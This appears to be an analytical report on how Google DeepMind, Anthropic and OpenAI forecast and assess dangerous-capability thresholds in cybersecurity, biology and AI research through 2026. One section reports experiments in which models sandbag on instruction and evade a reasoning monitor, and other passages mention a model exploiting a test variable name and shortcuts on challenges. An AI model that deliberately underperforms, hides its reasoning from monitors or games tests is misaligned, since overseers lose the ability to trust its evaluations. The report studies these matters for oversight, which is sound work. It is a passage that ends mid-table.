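Suppose that a CCL corresponds to a score of 80 and that models gain at most 30 points between rounds. The alert threshold should then be 50. If a model scores 45, its successors can reach at most 75 before the next round, so the company can wait until then. If a model scores 55, a successor might reach 85 and pass the CCL, but it might gain only two points.

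Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that when a model scores below an alert threshold, "we can assume" that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the critical capability level (CCL). A month later, the company softened this to say that such models were "unlikely" to do so. A score above the threshold removes this assurance but does not predict that a model will reach the CCL.

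The method works only if capability rises without sudden leaps, an assumption the company calls approximate continuity. The company therefore runs extra tests when it sees or expects an exceptional jump. Its response plan after an alert includes more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

### The cybersecurity warning

The card, updated on 9 May 2025, covered the March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The March version had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. At the time, a model met this CCL if it would cut the overall cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less of what they cost with 2024 AI tools. Such attacks include stealing sensitive data from well-protected organisations and disrupting critical infrastructure.

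In the card's summary of results, the company wrote that models might reach the CCL "in the foreseeable future". In the cybersecurity section, it wrote that "subsequent revisions in the next few months" could possibly produce a model that did. The second forecast is better because it has a rough deadline.

It rested mainly on about 50 hacking challenges that tested four skills: gathering information about a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Twelve of them were "hard", meaning at the level of an experienced professional. Both versions of the model solved 4 of the 12. In June, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's technical report on the whole model family, repeated the forecast and gave a score of 6 out of 12 for a newer version. The report called this "surprisingly high aptitude", but said that the model still struggled with many of the hard challenges and had not reached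 the CCL.

The company has not said what score would correspond to the CCL. Cybersecurity experts review the results and decide whether a model has reached that level, so outsiders could see the scores rise without knowing how close the models were to the CCL.

### The test in November

In August 2025 Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, some of which the company had made more realistic and therefore harder. It stayed below the CCL. The next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 11 of the 12 in November, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It solved two of the 11 by finding an unintended shortcut, but experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have solved them properly.

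Part of the rise may have come from changes in the testing. In November the company allowed up to 200 attempts at a challenge and let the model search the web. In June it had allowed up to 50 attempts and described a simpler set-up, in which the model could run commands and Python scripts.

Gemini 3 Pro solved almost all of the old challenges. Google DeepMind had expected this and commissioned 13 new ones, each simulating a complete attack with several stages, such as exploring a network after breaking into it and then breaking into another part. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. On this basis, the company found that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

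The definition had also changed on 22 September. The CCL now required enough uplift "for additional expected harm at severe scale" and no longer mentioned a tenfold fall in cost. The company did not publish a finding on whether Gemini 3 Pro met the definition that had applied in May. The model may have met it, since the company's main reason in June for ruling out the CCL, trouble with hard challenges, no longer applied.

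The new challenges are more realistic, but they are poorly suited to ruling out uplift. A model that gets through most of an attack and fails at the last stage scores zero, even though it could save a skilled attacker weeks. Google DeepMind had similarly written in June that failure on its older tests of automated attacks could rule out full automation but not uplift, because a model might still speed up people's work on parts of an attack that the tests left out. The new set covers more kinds of attack, which partly answers this objection. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still had difficulty with hard ones.

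### The models of 2026

The table tracks both warnings across the company's later models. "Alert" means that a model reached the alert threshold but the company found it below the CCL.

| Model | Date | Hard challenges solved | Cybersecurity | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 4 of 12 | Alert | Below alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, newer version | June 2025 | 6 of 12 | Alert | Below alert |
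| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 4 of 12, some made harder | Alert | Alert, CCL ruled out only later |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 of 12, and 0 of 13 in the new set | Alert | Below alert |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Not given | Alert | Below alert |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Not given | Below CCL | CCL judged unlikely |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Not given | Below CCL | CCL judged unlikely |
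| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Not given | Alert | Alert |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Not given | CCL judged unlikely | CCL judged unlikely |

After November 2025 the findings became harder to check because the model cards gave no cybersecurity scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported more cyber capability than in Gemini 3 Pro, but still not enough uplift for the CCL. Tests in Deep Think mode, which spends more computing power on each answer, showed no sign of higher capability, and the results were considerably worse after accounting for the cost of the extra computing.

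Google DeepMind did not run its full set of tests on the next two models. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) argued that neither model had meaningful new capabilities in the areas the company's framework covers, compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so neither was likely to reach a CCL. But both were much better at programming. On one test of long software tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12 per cent and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49 per cent. Skill at long programming tasks also helps with hacking, so the general argument alone would have been weak for cybersecurity. However, the company ran additional tests in that area and found both models below the CCL.

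These were smaller models, and a forecast about future models can only come true if the developer finishes them. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reported that Google had not yet released Gemini 3.5 Pro when it released the three Flash models in July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by then five months old, was still the company's most capable general model. A larger model in the spring might have produced a different result.

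One of the July models, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, was a restricted version that Google had tuned for security work. According to The Decoder, it scored 83.2 per cent on the CyberGym hacking benchmark, compared with 85.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had been treating its leading models as High in cybersecurity since February. The similar scores did not lead to similar classifications, but the two companies define their thresholds differently, so this doesn't show that either was wrong.

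Google DeepMind ran a full assessment again in August. Its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that the model had reached the cybersecurity alert threshold but not the critical capability level (CCL), and promised a longer report. A month later, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relied on those results to conclude that the next model was also unlikely to reach any threshold.

The first large model after that was Gemini 4 Carbon. Google announced it on 28 October, advertising "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and made it generally available on 10 November. A model can be ahead of its rivals without reaching a CCL, so the announcement does not show whether Carbon reached one.

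### Did the cybersecurity forecast miss?

Counting from 9 May 2025, "the next few months" ended between August and November. Google DeepMind reported on new versions in May, June, August and November and found that none had reached the CCL. If the May statement was a prediction that one would, it was wrong. After Anthropic and OpenAI made forecasts for their first biology thresholds, and OpenAI for its first cybersecurity threshold, each company ended up at least treating a model as if it had crossed the threshold in question. Google DeepMind had not done so for the CCL even after sixteen months.

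The best defence of the forecast is its tentative wording. The company wrote that it found a crossing "possible" and that revisions "could" lead to one. Someone who read this as a 20 per cent chance should have expected no crossing, and would have been right. Only a reader who took it to mean a crossing was more likely than not has grounds to fault it. The wording also fits how alert thresholds work, since reaching one means only that the company can no longer rule out a crossing before the next tests.

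An alert system should sometimes go off too early. If every alert came just before a crossing, the company would have set its alert thresholds too high to leave time for safeguards. The May alert was a reasonable trigger for preparation but less useful as a forecast, because no result within those few months could have proved it wrong. Every later model that the company fully tested also reached the cybersecurity alert threshold, so the alert no longer gave any information about timing.

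The outcome also depended on Google DeepMind's judgement. Under its framework, the company can label a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and apply matching safeguards. In November 2025, it did not use that label for Gemini 3 Pro in cybersecurity, although the model had solved nearly every challenge in the set behind the original warning. Three months later, OpenAI used a precautionary classification for GPT-5.3-Codex. If Google DeepMind had done the same for Gemini 3 Pro, its forecast would probably now count as a success.

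### The biological warning

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for the critical capability level (CCL) called CBRN Uplift Level 1. Like Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4, this was an assessment of an existing model rather than a forecast. Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests because Deep Think, which considers several lines of reasoning at once, differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the CCL itself, and released the model with extra safeguards in the meantime.

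That CCL described a model that could significantly help an attacker with few resources to use scientific procedures, and so greatly increase the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The main evidence came from 15 experts, eight inside the company and seven outside, who worked through specific attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but judged that it helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process.

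Other results were weaker. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test, but in longer written answers it did not consistently get through all the steps that would hold an attacker back. Outside testers found that it occasionally made errors that only an expert would notice, which is a serious problem for a non-expert attacker.

Google DeepMind got no advance notice from the alert threshold here. In June, after testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had written that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach any CCL outside cybersecurity. By 1 August, it could not rule out that one of those models had done so. In the earlier example, this would be like a model family going from below 50 to near 80 in one round.

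Deep Think may have been that much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the tests had also changed. Google DeepMind added an in-depth exercise with experts for Deep Think, and that exercise was one of the two main reasons for the alert. If the same experts had spent as long with Gemini 2.5 Pro, they might have put it above the alert threshold in the spring, which would have given the company some notice.

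In November Google DeepMind reported, in a single sentence without test scores, that "subsequent analysis confirmed" that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. The June forecast therefore held, though for a time the company could not tell whether it would. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the models they had classified as a precaution in mid-2025. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July comparison of seven developers, had rated Google DeepMind's reporting on biology and chemistry as moderately detailed and Anthropic's as highly detailed.

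Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a public test of laboratory knowledge, and about as well on virology questions. Yet Google DeepMind placed it below the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. The threshold had changed in the September version of the company's framework, which the company explained was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

The company had other evidence. Experts who questioned Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time by collecting public information, and that its instructions lacked the detail an attacker would need. The company also considered early results from a Panoplia Laboratories trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. Such a trial tests the capability described in the CCL much more directly than any written test, but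 the company did not include the figures in its report.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also below the CBRN alert threshold in February 2026. The company described its information as "highly accurate and actionable", whereas in November it had described Gemini 3 Pro's answers as accurate but only occasionally actionable. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold in August. Some experts got accurate, usable information from it for every stage of both attack scenarios they tried. The company still ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the CCL, because its average scores were modest and it provided certain details only when an expert steered it towards them. The second reason is relevant because the CCL concerns attackers with low or medium resources, who may not know what to ask.

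Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1*, in force since April 2026, had by this time added tracked capability levels, which cover significant risks that may appear at lower capabilities than the critical capability levels (CCLs) do. Gemini 3.7 Flash did not reach any of the tracked capability levels either.

### The forecasts that nothing would happen

When Google DeepMind finds that a model is below an alert threshold, it is in effect forecasting that its next models will not reach the CCL. These forecasts get little attention, but they have a good record. After testing Gemini 2.0, the company was confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any CCL, and it later found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not.

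Google DeepMind made the same implicit forecast about AI research after each full assessment. It uses RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people several hours and on which a good human solution scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73 in the spring of 2025, Deep Think 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. These models and Gemini 3.7 Flash were all below the alert threshold, which the company had set above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge.

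These forecasts were easier to get right than the cybersecurity warning, since most models don't reach a new threshold within a few months. Judging them accurate also means relying on the company's own findings that no CCL was reached. The company hasn't published its alert score for RE-Bench or the score at which it would consider a CCL reached.

### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, describes safeguards that make the model refuse requests that would lower the barriers to developing CBRN or cyber weapons. The company's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, assesses the model's abilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under xAI's own safety framework. Safeguards and tests are not forecasts about the next model, and a company may add safeguards without having found that a model crossed a threshold.

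Meta, Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. A framework commits a company to deciding whether its models have reached a threshold, but it need not include a prediction of when they will. These documents do not establish whether xAI, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon has ever forecast when its own models would reach a threshold, so none of the four can be judged on its forecasting.

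## Which higher thresholds do developers say they are approaching?

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in November 2026 that they had reached a threshold for AI research, but on different grounds. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had High capability, 75 days after finding that GPT-6 Astra did not. Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold because of what it expected from future models, about two months after judging that its leading model was "not close" to replacing its researchers. In biology, Anthropic is finding it harder to rule out the next level and OpenAI has begun preparing for it, but neither has published a date for reaching it.

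### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. It had faced a similar difficulty with biology a year earlier, and within three months it made a precautionary classification. This time, it rewrote its policy before it had classified any model as AI R&D-4. Claude Mythos Preview, which a few partners received in April 2026, was the first model it assessed under the new version.

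In the summaries it publishes for each model, Anthropic (2026) now separates two risks from AI systems that work by themselves. The first comes from models that people rely on heavily and that could use their access to sensitive systems to do lasting damage. Anthropic thinks this risk already applies to Claude Opus 4.7 and some earlier models. The second comes from AI that could replace whole teams of leading researchers or greatly accelerate their work. To assess this risk, Anthropic looks at whether a model could substitute for its research scientists and engineers, and whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress.

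Both of these require more than AI R&D-4, which concerned only an entry-level job. The doubling resembles the old upper threshold, AI R&D-5, which meant two years of progress in one. A Claude model could therefore have reached AI R&D-4 during 2026 without Anthropic having to announce it, and it may never be clear whether the February warning was right.

Anthropic's findings have been consistent under the new standard. In June, it released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and the same model with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public. In their system card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers in AI research and "on the expected trendline of improvement". In July, it found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 and again below the threshold. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as comparable or slightly stronger, and later that month it described Claude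 Opus 5.5 as at or slightly above Mythos 5.1. METR independently tested several of these models and reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's.

These descriptions suggest slow movement towards the threshold between June and September. But small steps can add up, as OpenAI argued when it classified ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Outsiders can't work out the total change from a description like "slightly stronger".

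Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent on an internal test built from real engineering problems that its staff had solved. The company thinks a model able to substitute for its research staff would score 85 per cent. These figures are much more useful to a forecaster than a verbal comparison because they show how far the model is below a stated level. A forecaster would still need scores from earlier models to estimate how fast the gap is closing. The 85 per cent figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, and no model that can substitute for its research staff exists to check it against.

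The doubling is harder to measure, because Anthropic has to separate the effect of AI from the effects of more computing power, more staff and better ideas. Large gains in one kind of work can also produce only a modest gain overall. If a project takes ten days, five of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding five times as fast, the project then takes six days. That is a speedup of about 1.7 times, which is short of a doubling. Staff could therefore truthfully report an enormous change in how they work while the company remained below its threshold.

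A sustained doubling is also visible only after it has gone on for some time. Anthropic took some precautions without waiting for one. It released Fable 5 with a filter for requests that could accelerate frontier AI development, alongside its filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, although it had found that the underlying model was below the AI research threshold.

### A threshold met by projection

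Anthropic made its November declaration in the securities filing that Zinner described. The declaration concerned future models, so it does not contradict the September finding about Opus 5.5. The company can believe that no existing model has doubled the pace of its research but that future ones will.

Anthropic's policy had allowed for projections of this kind since October 2024. Such a rule makes sense because a company that waits to confirm a sustained doubling will have been moving at twice the old speed the whole time it waited.

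Anthropic's forecast cannot be scored in the usual way, because predicting the capability was itself enough to meet the threshold. Whether the company was right depends on whether its models later produce the acceleration, but the threshold will have been formally met either way.

### Where OpenAI's models stood in the summer

In July 2026, OpenAI found that none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached High in AI research, an area it calls AI self-improvement. It found the same for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

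By then OpenAI had replaced some of its older tests. Models scored too high on one of them for it to be informative, and another included problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. The new set covers several parts of a researcher's work:

| Test | What the model has to do | What OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | 78.05%, below the indicative threshold for High |
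| Kernel writing | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Strong performance |
| Small-scale pretraining | Speed up the training of a small language model on one chip | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Post-training | Improve an open model on a chosen benchmark within five hours | Scores shown only in a chart |
| Machine learning competitions | Solve 72 data science problems | Scores shown only in a chart |

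The debugging test is the closest to ordinary research. Experienced OpenAI researchers had needed hours or days to solve each of the 41 bugs. Six of the tasks involve finding misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for. Astra's score of 78.05 per cent corresponds to solving 32 of the 41 tasks. OpenAI did not give the indicative threshold when it discussed the result, so readers cannot tell how far short Astra fell.

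On the pretraining test, a model's score is the share of the original training time it removes, so 50 per cent means that training takes half as long. The best human solution scores 72.38 per cent, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI cautioned that improving a small training run does not show that a model could design and operate a very large one, where mistakes are expensive and many problems appear only at full size.

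### How OpenAI could have an "intern" and still be below High

OpenAI also said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". This is compatible with a finding from the same month that its new flagship model was below the High threshold for AI research, mainly because the two statements describe different levels of ability. An intern can do useful work on a well-defined task while someone else chooses the task and checks the result. OpenAI's standard for High is a mid-career research engineer, who is expected to notice when a task was badly chosen and to debug an experiment that nobody else understands. Astra's remaining failures on the debugging test are roughly of this kind.

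The High threshold also describes an effect on the whole company, because it refers to an assistant for every researcher. A system that works as an intern on some projects, perhaps with a great deal of computing power, would not have that effect. An internal system that combines several models and tools can also meet a research goal, whereas the September assessment covered one model that OpenAI was about to release.

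OpenAI itself judges whether it has met its research intern goal and whether a model has reached High, but it has different incentives in each case, because meeting a public goal makes the company look successful while a High finding brings extra safeguards. Both statements may be correct, but the intern announcement is weak evidence of how close OpenAI was to High, because the company has more freedom to decide what counts as an intern than what counts as High.

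### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol does not. EconoTimes reported the same result in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the result was to be expected and credited OpenAI with "admitting this rather than dodging".

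OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it had deployed externally that meets its High threshold. A model used only inside the company could have met the threshold earlier, before 17 November. This possibility matters more for AI research than for the other areas, because a developer's own staff are the people most likely to use such a model to speed up AI development.

"Meets" is a stronger claim than "treating as High", the wording OpenAI has generally used for biology. But OpenAI's summaries can make stronger claims than its detailed assessments. In the overview of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI wrote that the model "reaches" High in biology, then explained in the biology section that this classification was a precaution. The AI research finding is probably more reliable, because OpenAI had placed three GPT-5.6 models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol below the threshold, so it was evidently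 not applying the label to every new model.

The episode is a poor test of forecasting because OpenAI's September assessment of AI self-improvement gave no estimate of when a model would reach High. The assessment did call debugging a possible "early bellwether" of research capability. A model reached High 75 days after the assessment. The intern announcement may have led some readers to expect this, but it did not mention a safety threshold.

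### Criticism of OpenAI's upper threshold

OpenAI has reached its High threshold. The next is Critical, which requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay written after the release of GPT-5.5, argues that this definition comes too late, cannot be measured and leaves OpenAI to certify itself.

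The argument that OpenAI's threshold comes late rests partly on how much progress would happen before it is met. If "several months" means six, research at five times the 2024 speed would produce 30 months of progress by then. The essay puts the total at roughly three years. Anthropic's doubling would allow two years of progress in one. Compared with the normal pace, Anthropic's rule would allow about one extra year of progress over a year, while OpenAI's would allow about two over six months. The essay also expects that a company that had reached five times the 2024 speed would quickly go on to ten or twenty times.

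OpenAI's alternative condition, the superhuman agent, does not require months of evidence. The essay dismisses it because a model that met it would already be better than the best human researchers, and because OpenAI has named no test for it.

The speed condition is also hard to measure. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, but offers no way to decide whether a later step is equally large. The essay cites an estimate by the research group Epoch of how fast pretraining algorithms improve, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. With the ordinary speed known only to within a factor of about three, researchers will have trouble recognising an acceleration. A fivefold change exceeds that uncertainty and might still be visible in pretraining if it lasted, but many recent gains came from later stages of training, where the measurements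 are worse.

The complaint about self-certification also applies to the High threshold. According to the essay, AI self-improvement was the only tracked area in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. The same was true of the capability assessments for GPT-6 Astra, where SecureBio tested biology and Irregular tested cybersecurity, but all the self-improvement tests were OpenAI's own. Some of these tests use private experiments and hardware, which makes outside testing harder but not impossible. Anthropic's findings have at least been accompanied by METR's results.

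The essay proposes a replacement based on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes successfully half the time. Development would halt when an independent body found that the horizon had passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. Two months is arbitrary, as the essay concedes, but people could forecast when models would reach it. The essay assumes that the horizon doubles about every three and a half months, which put the threshold roughly two years away.

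OpenAI admitted in its November finding that it had reached High, which answers one suspicion behind this criticism, that a company certifying itself might never admit to reaching a threshold. But OpenAI has less reason to be candid about Critical, because finding that a model had reached it could stop that model's development.

### Anthropic's second biological threshold

Anthropic has a second biological threshold above the one that triggers ASL-3. In 2025 this threshold was called CBRN-4, and the company confidently ruled out the next safety level for Claude Opus 4. Its 2026 equivalent, CB-2, covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has found every later model to be below the threshold, but with varying confidence.

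| Model | Date | Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Below; weaker overall than Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Below, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Below; comparable to Mythos 5 on automated tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Below, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Below; similar to Mythos 5.1 |

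The June statement comes closest to a warning. Anthropic added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In April, it had described CB-2 as covering models that significantly help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to make and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The two descriptions are similar, although they differ in how well resourced the attackers are, and the June one does not specify how destructive the weapons would be. A strict reader could ask why Mythos 5 was not at the threshold.

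The explanation seems to be that Anthropic reads CB-2 more strictly than the phrase "significantly help" suggests. By September, it was describing the threshold as the ability to functionally replace rare expert talent, which it considers the main obstacle to developing new weapons. A model could therefore help a team of experts a great deal and still not reach the threshold, because it couldn't replace the expert they lack. This reading has a sound basis, since a team that already has the right people was dangerous before AI.

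Under that reading, the most important evidence comes from experts who work with the models, and their complaints have changed little. In April they found that Opus 4.7 was good at combining published research but over-engineered its experiments and was poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. In September they reported that Mythos 5.1 had weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration. Opus 5.5 did not improve on these weaknesses. It sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and it made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area missed.

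The last of these is especially relevant to CB-2, because a team still needs an expert if only an expert can catch the model's mistakes.

Automated scores have risen faster than these judgements. On a test of designing new proteins to a specification, Mythos 5 scored 40.4 per cent in June and Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0 per cent in September. The test draws on some of the same knowledge as weapons work, but it does not measure weapons skill, and protein design has many legitimate uses. A single score may also mean little. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Mythos 5.1 did, but struggled to use the predictions to design new sequences.

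Anthropic has never published a date by which it expects a model to reach CB-2. But it has acted as though a model might be close, by restricting access to some dual-use biology research on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Although Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on automated tests, Anthropic did not apply these restrictions to it because other evidence suggested that Mythos 5 was stronger.

### OpenAI's preparations for Critical in biology

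OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026 that it was "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold". It was writing four detailed attack scenarios, had held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, and was considering safeguards for future models that "may" cross the threshold.

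This is weaker than the company's "we expect" forecast about High in 2025. Still, "crossing our Critical threshold" suggests that OpenAI thinks it will eventually have to deal with the crossing, and a company that didn't expect to cross the threshold would have little reason to hold the workshop.

Astra missed the indicative threshold on all four tests that OpenAI used as stand-ins for the ability to design new biological agents, so the scores do not suggest that reaching the higher threshold was imminent. The table gives the best score OpenAI reported for any version of Astra on each test.

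| What the model has to predict | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of AAV, a virus used to carry genes, will package | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How single changes to SHP2, a human protein, affect its function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter cells through which mammals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear next as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | Not given | 12.58 |

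From Sol to Astra, the SHP2 score moved a third of the way to the threshold, the coronavirus score moved about a sixteenth of the way, and the AAV score did not change. On the mutation test, the score measures how little probability a model gave to the mutations that occurred. If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, a model at the threshold would give those mutations about 24 times as much probability as Astra did.

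OpenAI described all of these thresholds as preliminary. For the three newer tests, it based the thresholds on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. A future finding could therefore result from a revised threshold as much as from a better model.

All four tests also require predictions, although OpenAI uses them to assess design. Haiku 5.5's results with RNA suggest that a model's skill at prediction can differ from its skill at design, so a model might pass these tests and still be poor at design. Design is also only one of five obstacles OpenAI identified. The others are creative ideas, help in the laboratory, help with operations, and laboratory automation.

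OpenAI had already abandoned two earlier tests. In one, a model had to pick the single working protein from five similar candidates, without being told that only one worked. Astra scored zero, against 7.6 per cent for Sol and a threshold of 30 per cent. A random pick would be right about a fifth of the time, so the zero probably reflects Astra's approach to the task more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of Astra had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a variable in the test software. In the other test, Astra's DNA designs beat those of a simple free tool 11 per cent of the time, far below OpenAI's threshold of 90 per cent.

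Outside testers saw more progress in practical work. SecureBio asked models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, and a version of Astra without its usual refusals reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for Sol. Astra was also the first model that SecureBio had seen produce usable protein designs within the test's limits on time and computing power. These results are relevant to the "full engineering cycle" part of the Critical threshold, which OpenAI's four prediction tests barely measure.

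The gains slowed in the autumn. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". OpenAI kept the model at High. Mowshowitz saw a small net improvement on the tests for Critical and thought the model had probably not reached that level, but was not confident.

### Could a model hide that it had crossed?

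Mowshowitz's doubt was partly about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. When developers find that a model is below a threshold, they assume that its scores reflect what it can do, and that assumption has become harder to check.

OpenAI tested sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, by telling GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their written reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

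The models did this on instruction, so the experiment shows that they can do it, but not whether they would do it without being told to. OpenAI reported no sign that GPT-6.2 Astra had held back on the biology or AI research tests. But Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This slightly weakens every 2026 finding that a threshold had not been reached, where developers assess that threshold mainly by ruling it out. It doesn't affect positive findings in the same way, because a model cannot fake a success that testers have verified.

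### Which forecasts are resolved?

Most of the statements about higher thresholds have no deadline, so none of them is overdue in early December 2026.

| Statement | Latest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: goal of an "automated research intern" | OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met the goal | Resolved, by OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI: High in AI research, with no published date | GPT-6.2 Astra met it on 17 November 2026 | Resolved |
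| Anthropic: AI R&D-4 increasingly difficult to rule out, February 2026 | Later assessments use a different standard | Open, and may stay open |
| Anthropic: future models will meet a threshold for AI research, November 2026 | Opus 5.5 was below the AI research threshold in September | Resolved on paper; open as a prediction about capability |
| Anthropic: CB-2 much less clearly ruled out, June 2026 | Opus 5.5 was below it in September | Open |
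| OpenAI: beginning to prepare for Critical in biology, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at High | Open |
| Dario Amodei: ASL-4 between 2025 and 2028, April 2024 | The range runs to the end of 2028 | Open |

Amodei's range is the only open forecast that can be proved wrong on a known date. The two biological statements could stay open for years without being proved wrong. Anthropic could make CB-2 easier to judge by publishing a target like the 85 per cent it gave for AI research. OpenAI already publishes indicative scores for Critical in biology, and would only need to add when it expects a model to pass them.

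## Does a precautionary classification make a forecast true?

A precautionary classification can make a forecast true if the developer predicted that a model would need stronger safeguards. It doesn't show whether a forecast that a model would have a dangerous capability was correct. Developers made both kinds of forecast in 2025, sometimes about the same models.

Scoring these forecasts is difficult because the same company makes the forecast, defines the threshold, runs most of the tests and announces the result. It can also change the definition in the meantime, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all done.

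### Three grounds for a classification

A developer may classify a model because it has shown the capability, because the developer cannot rule the capability out, or because the developer decided beforehand to apply the safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found to be Critical in cybersecurity, is the clearest case of the first, since it built a working attack on a well-defended browser. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could say only that it had not ruled out High capability. It treated gpt-5-thinking as High mainly to prepare the organisation for later models, which is close to deciding beforehand.

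Claude Opus 4 fits two of these descriptions, because Anthropic decided early to protect its next top model and then found that it could not rule out the capability. The grounds for a classification can also change, as when Astra went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in 25 days.

The table shows what each ground means for three differently worded forecasts.

| What the developer predicted | Capability shown | Capability not ruled out | Safeguards applied by prior decision |
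|---|---|---|---|
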